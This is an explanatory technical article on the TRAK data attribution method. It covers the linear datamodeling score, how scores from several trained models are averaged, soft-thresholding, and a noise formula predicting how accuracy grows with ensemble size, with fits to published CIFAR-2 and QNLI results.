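# How ensemble size and checkpoint choice affect the accuracy and cost of TRAK

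## What TRAK computes and how its accuracy is measured

TRAK is a method for data attribution, which means tracing a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023), mainly for neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Given a trained network and one of its predictions, TRAK assigns every training example a score, which is positive if the example raised the model's output for that prediction and negative if it lowered it.

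Park and colleagues test whether a training example raised a prediction by asking how the prediction would change if the model were trained on a different subset of the data. Training examples that resemble the test case don't necessarily have the largest effect, as their experiment with a small language model, mT5-small, shows. They fine-tuned the model on short encyclopedia abstracts and looked for the abstracts behind facts that it had newly learned. A keyword search called BM25 found abstracts stating the fact more reliably than TRAK did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 against 0.42 (a value of 1 would mean that a correct abstract always came first). They then removed abstracts and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts in question fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK had ranked highest, by 10% without BM25's choices, and by 12% without the abstracts that the dataset's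 labels marked as stating the fact. A model can apparently learn a fact from text that doesn't state it, such as learning that a person from Korea is a Korean from a sentence about Bulgarians.

### Datamodels: attribution by brute force

The direct way to answer the counterfactual question is to retrain, many times over. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned this into a regression problem. They fix a test example, draw random subsets of the training set, train a new model on each subset and record each model's output on the test example. Every training run supplies one observation, consisting of a list of zeros and ones (which examples were in the subset) and a number (the output). A datamodel is a linear function fitted to these observations. It has one weight βᵢ for each training example, and apart from a constant its prediction for a subset is the sum of the weights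 of the examples in it. The fit minimises

average over subsets of (sum of βᵢ in the subset − observed output)² + penalty × sum of |βᵢ|

The weights are the attribution scores. The penalty term regularises the regression by driving most weights to exactly zero, because any one prediction is expected to depend on relatively few training examples.

This takes thousands of training runs because each run contributes only one equation to the regression, which has an unknown weight for every training image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so there are 50,000 unknown weights for each test image. Each equation is also noisy, because training involves chance. The penalty reduces the number of runs needed but leaves it large. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, a regression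 on all 300,000 predicted the outputs for new subsets less accurately than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty. The same pool of models serves every test image, but for larger networks, training the pool still takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

On training subsets not used to fit them, datamodels predicted outputs that correlated above 0.99 with actual outputs averaged over 100 retrainings. That correlation pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, whatever the subset. In a more telling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate, for each of 300 test images, the smallest number of training images whose removal would make retrained models misclassify it. For a fifth of the test images, the estimate was below 40, less than 0.1% of the training set. Park and colleagues therefore treat datamodels as a kind of oracle,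 accurate but usually requiring too much computation to be practical. TRAK is meant to approximate datamodel scores using only a handful of trained models.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure the accuracy of attribution methods such as TRAK, because the alternatives have drawbacks. Judging the top-ranked training examples by eye is subjective, and visual similarity is a poor guide to influence. Measuring the true effect of deleting each example individually takes too much computation. Performance on a side task, such as finding mislabelled images, depends heavily on which task is chosen. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes LDS as the standard metric in the field.

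The LDS first converts scores into predictions. Let τ(z)ᵢ be the score of training example i for a test example z. The predicted output for a subset S is the sum of the scores of its members:

g(z, S) = Σ τ(z)ᵢ over all i in S

Now draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, all of the same size, and train models on each. Write f(z; S) for the output on z of a model trained on S. The score is

LDS(τ, z) = ρ( {f(z; S₁), …, f(z; Sₘ)}, {g(z, S₁), …, g(z, Sₘ)} )

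where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two lists put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

As a toy example, suppose an attribution method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, the scores 4, 2, 1 and −3 for some test image. The fourth column lists the outputs of models trained on four subsets of two examples each.

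| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| A, D | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

The method ranks two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order. The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

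The measure depends only on order, so the sums need not be on the same scale as the outputs (6 against 2.1, for example). Adding a constant to every score also does not affect the result, since all subsets are equally large. Four subsets are far too few, because a method that ranked them at random would reach 0.8 or better one time in six (in four of the 24 possible orders).

Park and colleagues use a correspondingly larger protocol. They draw 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and train five models on each, 500 in all. For each test example, they average the five outputs per subset, which removes some of the chance variation between runs. They then compute the rank correlation over the 100 subsets, repeat this for 2,000 randomly chosen test examples and report the mean. They resample the subsets to get a confidence interval. The remaining variation between runs adds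 some error to the results, but most published figures for TRAK come from this procedure or a similar one.

An LDS of 1 may be out of reach for any attribution method, because the predicted output is a sum, and a sum cannot represent an effect that appears only when two examples are both present. This limits every list of scores when a model's output is not close to a linear function of which examples are in the training set. The use of half-size subsets is also a choice, and a user who wants to know the effect of removing ten images is asking about a much smaller change. Park and colleagues also checked TRAK scores for CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, against subsets of 75%. The scores did well on largely the same test images at both sizes, though predictions became somewhat less accurate away from the size used to compute the scores.

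### TRAK for a single model

TRAK avoids retraining many models by doing a calculation on models that have already been trained. The calculation comes from logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. In 1981 Daryl Pregibon found a way to approximate, with little computation, the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression. His method starts from the fitted parameters and takes a single step of Newton's method, a standard optimisation procedure, towards the best fit for the remaining data. This works well for logistic regression because the output is linear in the parameters. TRAK first has to replace a neural network with a linear model because the network's output is not linear in its parameters.

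It begins with a suitable choice of output. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, TRAK works with

f = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. The usual training loss, −ln p, equals ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ) in terms of this quantity, and that is exactly the loss of a two-way logistic regression. A problem with a thousand classes thus becomes a single question, correct class or not, where a treatment class against class would have needed about a million. The choice also suits the additive predictions of the LDS: earlier work had found this kind of output close to linear in the training examples, whereas the loss itself bends sharply.

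Next comes the linear approximation. Write θ for the parameters in general and θ* for their values at the end of training. Near θ*,

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ (θ − θ*)

Here ∇f(z; θ*) is the gradient, which lists how fast the output on z changes with each parameter. Because the right-hand side is linear in θ, training the network now resembles fitting a logistic regression that uses each example's gradient as input instead of its pixels or words. Park and colleagues rely on theoretical work on very wide networks, which gives some reason to expect the approximation to hold, but they do not prove that it holds for the networks they study.

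The gradients have millions of entries or more, too many to work with directly. TRAK compresses each gradient to k coordinates by random projection, which means multiplying it by a matrix P of random numbers. The same P is used for every gradient.

φ(z) = Pᵀ ∇f(z; θ*)

A 1984 result of Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that such a projection approximately preserves inner products. The inner product of two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and it measures how far they point the same way. The method needs only inner products because, when a model learns by small gradient steps and the gradients stay roughly constant, the effect of training example i on the output for z depends on the two gradients only through their inner product. The projection is itself a large computation. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, the matrix P alone would fill more than a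 terabyte, so Park and colleagues wrote software that generates its entries as needed without storing them.

On CIFAR-2, the LDS initially rose with the number of coordinates k, as expected from a more faithful compression, but fell beyond a certain point. Park and colleagues hypothesize that a tighter compression also protects against overfitting.

With n training examples, let Φ be the table of n rows and k columns whose rows are their compressed gradients. The scores of all n examples for the test example z are then

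τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

The outer factors, φ(z) and Φᵀ, compare the test example with each training example. Without the middle factor, the comparison would be a plain inner product, which is large when a parameter change that raises the output on the training example also raises it on the test example.

The matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ corrects for redundancy among the training examples. When many gradients point in the same direction, each gets less weight, because the others would largely make up for its absence. Together, the first three factors are the weights that a least-squares linear regression uses to combine its training targets into a prediction for a new case.

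Q is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability the model gives to that example's correct class. An example the model gets right with 99% confidence has a factor of 0.01, and one at 60% has a factor of 0.4. By the end of training, confidently fitted examples barely change the parameters, so deleting one should have little effect.

Suppose that k = 2 and that the training set consists of three near-identical photographs, each with compressed gradient (1, 0), and one unusual photograph with (0, 1). The test image has (1, 1). Plain inner products would give all four photographs a score of 1. The redundancy correction divides each lookalike's score by three and leaves the unusual photograph at 1. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the lookalikes and 0.8 on the unusual photograph, Q multiplies these scores by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively,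 so the final scores are about 0.033 for each lookalike and 0.2 for the unusual photograph. One weakness is that the lookalikes' scores add up to only 0.1, even though removing all three would leave the model with nothing from which to learn that direction. The formula approximates the effect of deleting one example, but the LDS applies it to the deletion of half the training set.

On CIFAR-2, the formula reached an LDS of 0.499 when averaged over models with k = 2,000. Removing (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ lowered the LDS to 0.056, about the level of TracIn, an older method that compares gradients directly. Removing Q instead lowered it to 0.391. On CIFAR-10, with 100 models, restricting the gradients to the network's last layer lowered the LDS from 0.413 to 0.120.

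Pregibon's full formula has two further factors, both of which Park and colleagues left out. One is a denominator that adjusts for how strongly an example determines its own fit. Including it made no difference to the LDS. The other is a set of weights p(1 − p) inside the inverse matrix. These weights are part of the theoretical formula, but including them lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.403. Park and colleagues therefore arrived at TRAK's formula partly by trial and error, with CIFAR-2 as the main test bed, so results on CIFAR-2 are slightly weaker evidence than results on the other datasets.

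### The four test settings

Most of the evidence on TRAK's accuracy comes from four combinations of dataset and network. Three use ResNet image classifiers trained from scratch. ResNet is a common network design, and the number in a model's name indicates its depth. The fourth combination uses BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a given question.

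| Setting | Task | Network | Passes through the training data | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | cats against dogs | ResNet-9 | 100 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten classes of small photographs | ResNet-9 | 24 | 20,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes of photographs | ResNet-18 | 15 | 15,000 |
| QNLI | does the sentence answer the question? | BERT-base | 20 (fine-tuning) | 4,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, as does QNLI after Park and colleagues cut the original set roughly in half. ImageNet has about 1.3 million, or about 1,300 per class. One QNLI case illustrates which training examples get high and low scores. The test question asked what genre of music the band Lindisfarne belongs to. It was paired with a sentence calling them a folk-rock group, and the correct label was yes, meaning that the sentence answers the question. The training example with the highest score asked about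 the genre of music at a nightclub and was also labeled yes. The one with the lowest score asked what genre Madonna started out in and was labeled no.

Some details of the set-up affect the LDS but have little to do with attribution. Park and colleagues removed a final non-linear step from BERT because it flattened the outputs, and this change raised the LDS. In their main results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they also set all but the largest scores for each test image to zero, which helped there but not on the two-class tasks. Their experiments on individual components often omit this zeroing and use a smaller k. The difference between an LDS of 0.3 in one experiment and 0.4 in another on the same dataset can therefore be due entirely to different settings, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

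### Two runs, two sets of scores

Everything in the formula depends on θ*, the final parameters of one training run. A number called the seed determines the run's random starting parameters and the random order in which it goes through the data. Training with a different seed but the same data, network and procedure produces a different model. Its overall accuracy will be much the same, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that such models can differ vastly in their individual predictions. The gradients φ(z) and Φ and the probabilities in Q also differ between the two models, so TRAK gives the same training example different scores in the two runs. The random projection adds some further variation.

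Both runs used the same training data, so the data cannot explain the difference between those two scores. The LDS compares scores against model outputs averaged over several retrainings. Anything peculiar to one run's scores has no counterpart in those averages, so it acts as noise and tends to lower the correlation. Park and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over several trained models, but each additional model requires another training run unless a substitute that takes less compute can be used.

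## How TRAK combines the scores of several models

TRAK combines results from M models to average out the chance differences between training runs. Park and colleagues train each model on a different random part of the training set. They then average two parts of the formula separately across the models and multiply the averages together, rather than computing each model's scores and taking the mean.

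One part is Q, which holds one minus the correct-class probability for each training example. The other part is everything to the left of Q in the formula, and it depends on the model only through inner products of gradients. A function that compares two examples by an inner product is called a kernel, so the number this part gives to a training example can be called a kernel value. For a training set of n examples and one test example, the procedure is as follows.

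1. Draw a random subset of the training set, usually half of it.
2. Train a model on the subset.
3. Draw a new random projection matrix P.
4. For all n training examples, including those outside the subset, compute the gradient at the model's final parameters, compress it with P, and record the example's Q value.
5. Compress the test example's gradient with the same P and compute the n kernel values.
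6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are M models.
7. Average the kernel values over the models, average the Q values over the models, and multiply the two averages for each training example.
8. Optionally, shrink the scores and set the small ones to zero (soft-thresholding).

Written as a formula, with j numbering the models from 1 to M, the scores after step 7 are

τ(z) = [ (1/M) Σ φⱼ(z)ᵀ (ΦⱼᵀΦⱼ)⁻¹ Φⱼᵀ ] × [ (1/M) Σ Qⱼ ]

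TRAK's software library follows the same order. MadryLab's *Source code for trak.traker* sums the kernel values and the Q values separately across models, divides each total by the number of models, and multiplies the results. The library saves each model's features to disk and can combine those of any chosen models, so a user who has processed 20 models can also compute scores from only five or ten of them. Its scoring routine ends at step 7 and leaves soft-thresholding to the user.

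### Averaging the two parts separately

The order of averaging and multiplying matters because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. For any one training example,

average of (kernel value × Q) = (average kernel value) × (average Q) + covariance

The covariance is positive if models with high kernel values also tend to have high Q values, and negative if they tend to have low Q values. Suppose two models give a training example kernel values of 1 and 3 and Q values of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each model's two values gives finished scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Averaging the kernel and Q values separately gives 2 and 0.5, whose product is 1.0, so the covariance is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

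As the number of models M grows, the two procedures converge to different scores unless the kernel values and Q values are uncorrelated. Their covariance also varies across training examples, so it can change which subsets rank highest.

Joint averaging, which means averaging the finished scores, also makes poorer use of the models, because it in effect weights each model's kernel value by that model's Q value. If nine models are 99.9% confident about a training example and a tenth is only 60% confident, the tenth receives about 98% of the weight, and the average of the ten kernel values is almost as noisy as a single one. Such unequal confidence is likely in TRAK, because only about half of the models are trained on any given example. If a model's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, Q is exactly zero and the model's kernel value contributes nothing to the joint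 average.

Park and colleagues say only that they average separately mainly for numerical stability, which may refer to problems of this kind. In their test on CIFAR-2, separate averaging reached an LDS of 0.499 and joint averaging 0.416. Leaving out Q gave 0.391, so joint averaging lost most of the improvement from Q. The test doesn't show whether this loss came from the noisier average or from the different scores that joint averaging converges to.

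Q does not always help. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of whether small models can stand in for large ones when predicting the effects of training data, uses TRAK without it. Many of the study's models were so confident that Q contained many zeros, which made the corresponding attribution scores zero and sharply lowered the LDS. Dropping Q did no harm and often helped. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-2 result, but the algorithm in *Small-to-Large Generalization* trains every model on the full training set, so every model can fit every example. If all M models give an example a Q of zero, the average is also zero, and so is the example's score, even with separate averaging. Without Q, only one part is left to average, so separate and joint averaging are the same.

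In later work, Vary and colleagues use both kinds of averaging. They divide their models into groups, combine the models in each group by separate averaging, and then average the groups' finished scores. Their groups contain 1, 10 or 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 1 or 5 on QNLI. With groups of one, this is the same as joint averaging. They treat each group as an independent repeat, so they can measure how much the scores vary between groups. Grouping also means that two published results for TRAK with 20 models can come from different calculations, such as one group of 20 and 20 groups of one.

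### Averaging estimates rather than kernels

One could also average over the models before computing any scores. Each model defines a Gram matrix, a table of inner products between the gradients of all pairs of training examples. One can average these matrices and apply TRAK's formula once, to the average. Park and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-2. They used the Cholesky decomposition, a standard factorisation, to turn the averaged matrix into a list of features for each example, and put those features into the formula in place of the compressed gradients. The LDS was 0.120, compared with 0.499 for the usual method.

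They conclude that a collection of kernel predictors, one per model, approximates the network better than a single kernel predictor. In practice, the redundancy correction (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ works best when applied to the model whose gradients were used to compute it. Two photographs may have nearly parallel gradients in one training run and quite different ones in another. Averaging the gradient tables across models before applying the correction produces an intermediate similarity that may not hold in either run.

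Two other differences between the methods could account for part of the gap. The first is how they handle the scale of the gradients. If all gradients of one model were twice as long, its kernel values would stay the same, because the inverse matrix cancels the change. But the entries of its Gram matrix would be four times as large, so the model would dominate the averaged table. This effect is probably small among models that share a training procedure.

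The difference in compression may matter more. The usual method uses k = 2,000 coordinates for each model, while a Cholesky decomposition yields up to one per training example, or up to 10,000 for CIFAR-2. Since the LDS on CIFAR-2 falls when k becomes too large, some of the drop in LDS may be due to weaker protection against overfitting. The experiment is good evidence against averaging Gram matrices in this particular way, but weaker evidence for Park and colleagues' explanation.

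### Why each model trains on a random subset

The theoretical reason for the subsets comes from the datamodels that TRAK tries to approximate. Take the many models that a datamodel needs, each trained on a random half of the data, and pick a training example i. A simple estimate of its effect is the average output of the models that trained on i minus the average output of the models that did not. A random subset containing i is the same thing as a slightly smaller random subset to which someone has added i. Ignoring the difference of one example in size, the estimate therefore equals

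average over random subsets S of [ f(z; S with i added) − f(z; S) ]

which is the expected leave-one-out effect of i. Datamodel weights are roughly a regularised version of this quantity. TRAK's formula for a single model estimates the leave-one-out effect for one particular training set, so approximating the expected effect requires an average over different training sets as well as different seeds.

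Taken literally, this argument favours joint averaging, because the finished score is what estimates the leave-one-out effect for each subset. Separate averaging departs from the derivation, and the arguments for it are numerical stability and the result on CIFAR-2.

The second reason is duplicated data. Suppose a training set contains two copies of an image, and a model's output on some test image is higher by 1 if it trained on at least one copy. Removing either copy alone from the full training set doesn't change the output, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, even though removing both would lower the output by 1. If models instead train on random halves of the training set, adding one copy to a subset raises the output by 1 whenever the other copy is absent, which happens about half the time. Each copy then has an expected effect of 0.5, and the two effects add up to the correct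 total of 1. The same reasoning applies to groups of similar images.

TRAK's formula estimates what would happen if a model had trained without one of its examples, so in principle each model should contribute only to the scores of the examples in its training subset. But Park and colleagues found that the estimates were marginally better when every model contributed to the scores of all n examples. One possible reason is that each example's score is then averaged over M models instead of about M/2.

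Scoring all n examples with every model also changes how TRAK handles duplicates. The matrix Φⱼ contains all n examples whatever the subset, so the redundancy correction counts both copies of an image even in a model that trained on neither. The subset affects the scores through the model's gradients and through Q. In the earlier example, three near-identical training photographs each have a kernel value of one third and a Q of 0.1 in a model trained on all of them. A random half contains none of the three about one time in eight. If Q rises to 0.5 in those cases and stays at 0.1 otherwise, its average is 0.15. If the kernel values also stay the same, the photographs' combined score rises from 0.1 to 0.15. This increase is in the right direction but far smaller than in the idealised case of two copies.

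Park and colleagues' ablations do not compare subset training with training every model on the full data, so it is hard to say how much subset training improves the LDS. Their algorithm allows either, since the subset can be any fraction of the training set, including all of it. Vary and colleagues use random halves, while *Small-to-Large Generalization* uses the full set.

Scores from models trained on half the data seem to remain informative about models trained on all of it. Park and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. This lowered the model's similarity score for the pair by an average of 0.36, on a scale normalised to the spread of similarities in the dataset. Removing the 400 examples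 that CLIP itself rated most similar to the pair lowered the score by only 0.11.

### Soft-thresholding

Even after averaging, most training examples have a score that is small but not zero. Soft-thresholding, an established method for removing noise in statistics, chooses a cut-off t and changes the scores as follows:

- a score above t becomes the score minus t
- a score below −t becomes the score plus t
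- any score in between becomes 0

With t = 0.5, the scores 2, 0.4, −0.1 and −1.2 become 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.7. The large scores keep their order but move closer to zero.

The small scores can lower the LDS a lot because it adds up so many of them. In a hypothetical example, one CIFAR-10 training image changes a test output by 1 and has the correct score, while the other 49,999 have no effect but receive random scores of typical size 0.01. Across random halves of the data, the real effect gives the predicted output a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors add variation with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs then falls to about 0.4, even without noise in the retraining. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove almost all of the errors and bring the correlation close to 1.

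Some small scores reflect small but real effects, so soft-thresholding improves the LDS only if it removes more error than signal. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. Park and colleagues offer the intuition that a prediction depends on fewer training examples when there are more classes. In a two-class task, many examples may each contribute a little, and deleting their scores would then remove useful information from the sum.

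In both cases where they used it, Park and colleagues fixed the number of non-zero scores, which then determined the cut-off for each test example. For CIFAR-10, they chose this number by cross-validation on the models that had produced the scores, provided M was at least 20. They could do this because each model was trained on a known random subset. For any candidate number, one can predict each model's output by adding up the remaining scores in its subset, compare the predictions with the actual outputs, and keep the candidate with the highest LDS. This requires no further training runs, so the comparison with other methods stays fair. They presumably required 20 models because a rank correlation over a handful of subsets provides very little information.

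Models that all trained on the full data cannot be used for cross-validation, since their training sets do not differ, so the user has to choose the number of non-zero scores some other way. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues skipped cross-validation and kept 1,000 non-zero scores per test image, because each class has about 1,300 training images. This sets more than 99.9% of the scores to zero.

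## How accuracy grows with the number of models

### The published measurements

With only one model, TRAK predicts the results of retraining poorly. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 for one model, 0.203 for five and 0.516 for 100. They plotted a full curve for CIFAR-2 and gave isolated values for the other settings.

| Setting | M | LDS | k | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
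| CIFAR-2 | 1 | 0.096 | probably 4,000 | no |
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 4,000 | no |
| CIFAR-2 | 100 | 0.516 | unstated | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 20,000 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.308 | 1,000 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.355 | 4,000 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.413 | unstated | no |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 4,000 | no |
| QNLI | 100 | 0.589 | unstated | no |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 15,000 | yes |

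These figures come from several experiments with different settings, so not every difference between rows is due to M. On CIFAR-10, the LDS with 100 models ranges from 0.308 to 0.413, so the rise from 0.271 at 20 models to 0.413 at 100 reflects changes in k and thresholding as well as the 80 extra models. On CIFAR-2 and QNLI, k is the only setting that may have changed. The confidence intervals are narrow (±0.003 for CIFAR-2 with five models), but they cover only the choice of evaluation subsets. A different set of five models might have given a somewhat different LDS.

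The individual scores also move closer to datamodel weights as M grows. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two over all training images with a non-zero datamodel weight. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the correlation was 0.19 with 20 models and 0.26 with 100. For TracIn and influence functions, an older family of gradient-based methods, it was between 0.00 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.26 looks low next to an LDS of about 0.4. One likely reason is that rank correlation counts the order of the many tiny weights as much as the order of the few large ones, and tiny weights are hard for both TRAK and datamodels to estimate.

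Averaging also helps with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), using gradients from up to eight independently trained models raised the LDS of both TRAK and a variant called D-TRAK. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, describe sensitivity to the randomness of training as a general weakness of gradient-based attribution. They say good results take tens of models, which they consider impractical when the models are very large.

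In practice, ensembles of large models are often far smaller. For its language-model experiments, *Small-to-Large Generalization* trained three models of each size on different random subsets and used them to score 80 million training examples. Such a small ensemble loses more accuracy when the scores of a single model are noisier.

### A formula for the growth

Vary and colleagues derive the relationship between M and the LDS from a simple description of the noise. Take one test example, and call each model's finished list of scores a member of the ensemble. Adding up member j's scores over a training subset S gives a prediction gⱼ(S), which splits into two parts:

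gⱼ(S) = G(S) + eⱼ(S)

Here G(S) is the prediction from averaging over infinitely many members. The error eⱼ(S) is member j's deviation from G(S) due to its seed, training subset and random projection. The errors average to zero and are independent between members.

Averaging M members leaves G(S) as it is and divides the variance of the error by M. Across subsets, the averaged prediction then has the variance

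Var(G) + Var(e) / M

Now let F(S) be the output on the test example after training on S, averaged over many retrainings. The errors have nothing to do with F, so on average the covariance between the prediction and F is the same for every M. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so only the standard deviation of the prediction changes with M. This gives

LDS(M) = ceiling / √(1 + c/M), where c = Var(e) / Var(G)

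The ceiling is the correlation between G and F, and c is the attribution noise ratio of a single member. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation in the LDS is named, described the idea behind the formula in 1904: measurement error in one variable weakens its correlation with another.

When M is much smaller than c, the LDS is roughly proportional to the square root of M, so quadrupling the number of models about doubles it. The LDS reaches half of the ceiling at M = c/3 and about 71% at M = c. It reaches 90% when 1/√(1 + c/M) = 0.9, which gives c/M = 1/0.81 − 1 ≈ 0.235, or M ≈ 4.3c. Reaching 95% takes more than twice as many models, about 9.3c.

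According to the formula, extra models raise the LDS only by removing irrelevant variation from the predictions. Park and colleagues instead suggest that the gradients of independently trained models capture non-overlapping information. The two explanations are compatible if each model gives a different, noisy estimate of the same average.

### Where the formula is only approximate

The derivation requires independent models, which can be obtained by training each one separately with a different seed. Checkpoints from a single run share much of their training history, so their errors can be correlated, and averaging them may remove less noise.

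A second difficulty is that the formula averages finished scores, whereas TRAK averages kernel values and Q values separately. For one training example, let v and q be the long-run averages of the two parts, and let a and b be the errors that remain in them after averaging over M models. TRAK's score is then

(v + a)(q + b) = vq + (vb + qa) + ab

The middle term behaves like the noise in the formula, with a variance proportional to 1/M. The last term's variance shrinks like 1/M², and its mean is 1/M times the covariance between the two parts. For M = 1, the score is one model's finished score. As M grows, the covariance contribution vanishes and the scores approach a somewhat different value. The formula should therefore describe TRAK better when M is large than over the first few models.

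The derivation also concerns the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for a single test example, while the LDS averages rank correlations over many. If predictions and outputs follow a joint bell curve, one can convert between the two:

rank correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(ordinary correlation / 2)

For example, an ordinary correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.483. Vary and colleagues compared the two correlations across 220 combinations of dataset, method, ensemble size and number of retrainings. The two differed by at most about 0.02, and the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 after allowing for the finite number of subsets. Mixing test examples with different values of c adds another small error, because the average of several such curves does not have exactly the same shape as any one of them.

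The formula does not include soft-thresholding, which removes noise in a different way. It probably especially helps small ensembles, because their scores are the noisiest.

### Fitting the formula to CIFAR-2

Three measurements exist for CIFAR-2 and the formula has two unknowns, so two of the values can determine c and the ceiling and the third can serve as a check. This calculation appears in neither paper. From M = 1 and M = 100,

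(1 + c) / (1 + c/100) = (0.516 / 0.096)² ≈ 28.9

which gives c ≈ 39 and a ceiling of 0.096 × √40.2 ≈ 0.61. For five models, the formula then predicts an LDS of 0.205, against the measured 0.203. Converting to ordinary correlations and back changes c to 38 and leaves the other two figures almost the same.

| M | LDS from the formula | Share of the ceiling | Measured LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 (fitted) | 16% | 0.096 |
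| 5 | 0.205 | 34% | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 45% | |
| 20 | 0.354 | 58% | |
| 50 | 0.456 | 75% | |
| 100 | 0.516 (fitted) | 85% | 0.516 |
| 200 | 0.557 | 91% | |

On this fit, reaching 90% of the ceiling takes about 167 models. Going from five models to ten adds 0.07 to the LDS, while going from 100 to 200 adds 0.04.

The agreement at M = 5 is encouraging, but one point is a weak test, especially as the value for 100 models may come from a different k. The formula fits a reduced version of TRAK less well. When Park and colleagues used only the gradients of the network's last layer, the LDS was 0.006 with one model and between 0.120 and 0.198 with 100 models, depending on the dataset. That is at least a twentyfold rise, while the formula allows at most a factor of √100 = 10. The discrepancy may be chance, since a value as close to zero as 0.006 could easily be off by a factor of two. It may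 also reflect the change of target that separate averaging brings.

For QNLI, the two published values give c ≈ 13 and a ceiling of about 0.62, and it takes around 54 models to reach 90% of that ceiling. Both values are needed to determine the two unknowns, so they can't also be used to check the fit. A lower c than on CIFAR-2 would make sense, because every QNLI run starts from the same pretrained BERT model, so two runs should differ less than two image classifiers trained from scratch. The settings behind the CIFAR-10 values vary too much for a similar fit.

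The ensembles of three language models in *Small-to-Large Generalization* would reach 27% of the ceiling if c were 39 and 43% if c were 13. A user of three models would want to know which value of c is closer to the truth without first training 100 models.

### Forecasting from a few models

Extrapolating from the LDS at two small values of M is unreliable. On CIFAR-2, the values for M = 1 and M = 5 alone give c ≈ 33 and a ceiling of 0.56. Raising the M = 5 value from 0.203 to 0.206, which is still within its confidence interval, gives c ≈ 46 and a ceiling of 0.66. Lowering it to 0.200 gives c ≈ 25 and a ceiling of 0.49. When M is far below c, the LDS is close to ceiling × √(M/c), so a high ceiling with very noisy scores produces almost the same curve as a lower ceiling with cleaner scores.

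Vary and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the noise directly from the disagreement between ensemble members. If two members predict the outputs for the same subsets, subtracting one set of predictions from the other cancels G and leaves only the difference between their errors.

1. For each pair of members, compute the variance of the difference across subsets and halve it. The average over all pairs estimates Var(e).
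2. Compute the variance of the members' averaged predictions and subtract Var(e)/M₀, where M₀ is the number of members. The result estimates Var(G).
3. Divide the first estimate by the second to get c for this test example, and take the median over all test examples.
4. Measure the LDS of the M₀ members against retrained models, and scale it up to the desired M:

LDS(M) ≈ LDS(M₀) × √( (1 + c/M₀) / (1 + c/M) )

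For two members, the estimate of Var(G) in step 2 is exactly the covariance between their predictions, so their correlation is 1/(1 + c). With c = 39, two single-model TRAK predictions would have a correlation of 0.025. Across 300 subsets, two unrelated sets of predictions typically have a correlation of around ±0.06 by chance, so an estimate of c from one pair is very rough for any one test example. Five members give ten pairs for estimating c.

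Only step 4 involves retraining. The predictions in the first three steps are sums of scores, which one can compute for any number of subsets. One can even compute c without subsets, directly from the members' lists of scores, because the variance of the summed scores over all subsets of a given size is proportional to the variance of the scores across the training set. A user who cannot retrain any models for evaluation can therefore still estimate what fraction of the ceiling M models reach, 1/√(1 + c/M), but not the ceiling itself.

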